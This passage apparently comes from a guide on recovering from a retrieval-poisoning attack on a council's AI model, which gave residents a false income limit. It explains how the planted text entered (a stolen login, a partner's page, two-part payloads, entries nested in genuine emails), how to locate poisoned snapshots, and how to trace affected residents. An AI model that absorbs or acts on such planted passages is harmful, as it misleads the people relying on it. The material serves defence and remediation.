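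The search can go wrong if answers vary between runs. Suppose a poisoned snapshot produces 35,000 only 60% of the time. A single test of snapshot 48 then has a 40% chance of making it look clean, which would send the search into snapshots 49–64. If the council asks the question $m$ times and counts the snapshot as bad when any answer is wrong, the chance of missing the poison is

$$(1 - 0.6)^m,$$

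or about 1% with five repeats. If clean snapshots sometimes give the wrong answer too, the council has to compare how often each one does so. Another option is to leave out the model and compare which passages the search returns, since that usually varies much less.

The search can also miss part of the poison when it arrives in several parts. *Who Taught the Lie?* tests an attack that works only when the model receives two planted texts together. In the council's case, snapshot 42 might add a table of "proposed limits" that includes 35,000, and snapshot 50 might add a sentence saying that the proposed limits now apply. The search would point to snapshot 50. If the council removed only the sentence, the table would stay in the store for the attacker to use again. RAGOrigin might find both parts, since it classified 96–100% of texts correctly in tests of this attack.

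Halving also assumes that every snapshot after the first bad one is bad. A false passage might enter in snapshot 20, drop out of the search results when the council adds better guidance in snapshot 30, and return when that guidance expires in snapshot 46. Halving could then identify 46 as the first bad snapshot instead of 20. If each test takes only a few seconds, the council might as well test all 64 snapshots.

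### Why the latest backup may restore the poison

Restoring the most recent backup works only if the damage is newer than the backup. Here, snapshots 42 to 63 all contain the false limit. If the council deleted old versions after 30 days, it would have no clean copy left after 22 weeks. It should therefore keep snapshots, and the logs that refer to them, for longer than an error is likely to go unnoticed.

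Snapshot 41 gives the correct limit, but going back to it would undo the legitimate changes in 23 releases. It has also passed only one test and might contain other false statements. It is better to reverse the bad change in the current approved text and publish the result as snapshot 65. If that takes more than a few hours, the council can keep the topic blocked. The council should also mark snapshots 42 to 64 as withdrawn, so that nobody chooses one of them in a later emergency.

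Before building snapshot 65, the council has to close the route the false text came through, or the same stolen login or partner's web page could supply it again. Officers should also review everything else from that account or source, because an attacker who got one false figure approved may have tried others.

### False entries inside genuine documents

As MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* notes, nobody can directly delete a false document that an attacker has nested inside a regular entry. If that entry is a partner's email, deleting the whole email would also remove the partner's genuine information.

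The positions logged by Cui and Liu's system would reveal the nesting, since the false document and the genuine text around it are in the same stored passage. An editor then has to cut the false block out of the source text and rebuild the index. The block may also be in a neighbouring passage, because passages often overlap, or in replies that quote the email. The council should search the whole store for the block's wording before publishing.

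### Replacing what the old snapshots produced

A clean build replaces the passages, embeddings and index, along with any descriptions or graph links that a model derived from the false text. It doesn't change copies outside the snapshot, so the council also has to clear cached answers, restart every instance of the assistant that has the old data in memory, and check saved notes and FAQ pages for the false figure.

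The council should then repeat the test question in several wordings and check the retrieved passages as well as the answers. The model could answer correctly even when a second planted passage has been retrieved, if it happens not to use that passage.

### Finding the residents who received wrong answers

If 40 residents a day asked about the income limit, the assistant answered about 6,160 such questions in 22 weeks. The logs record which of those answers used the altered passage. Searching the answers for "35,000" would miss one that told an applicant earning 33,000 only that they could apply. Rerunning every logged question with snapshot 65 would be more thorough. A program could then pick out the answers that differ in substance, and an officer could check them.

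The council may not be able to identify the residents from the logs, since they can use the assistant without an account. But people who relied on the false limit probably applied, so the council can look for applications from households earning between 30,000 and 35,000. If the attacker had lowered the limit to 25,000 instead, most of the people harmed would never have applied. The council would have no record of them, so it would have to publish a correction and perhaps reopen applications.
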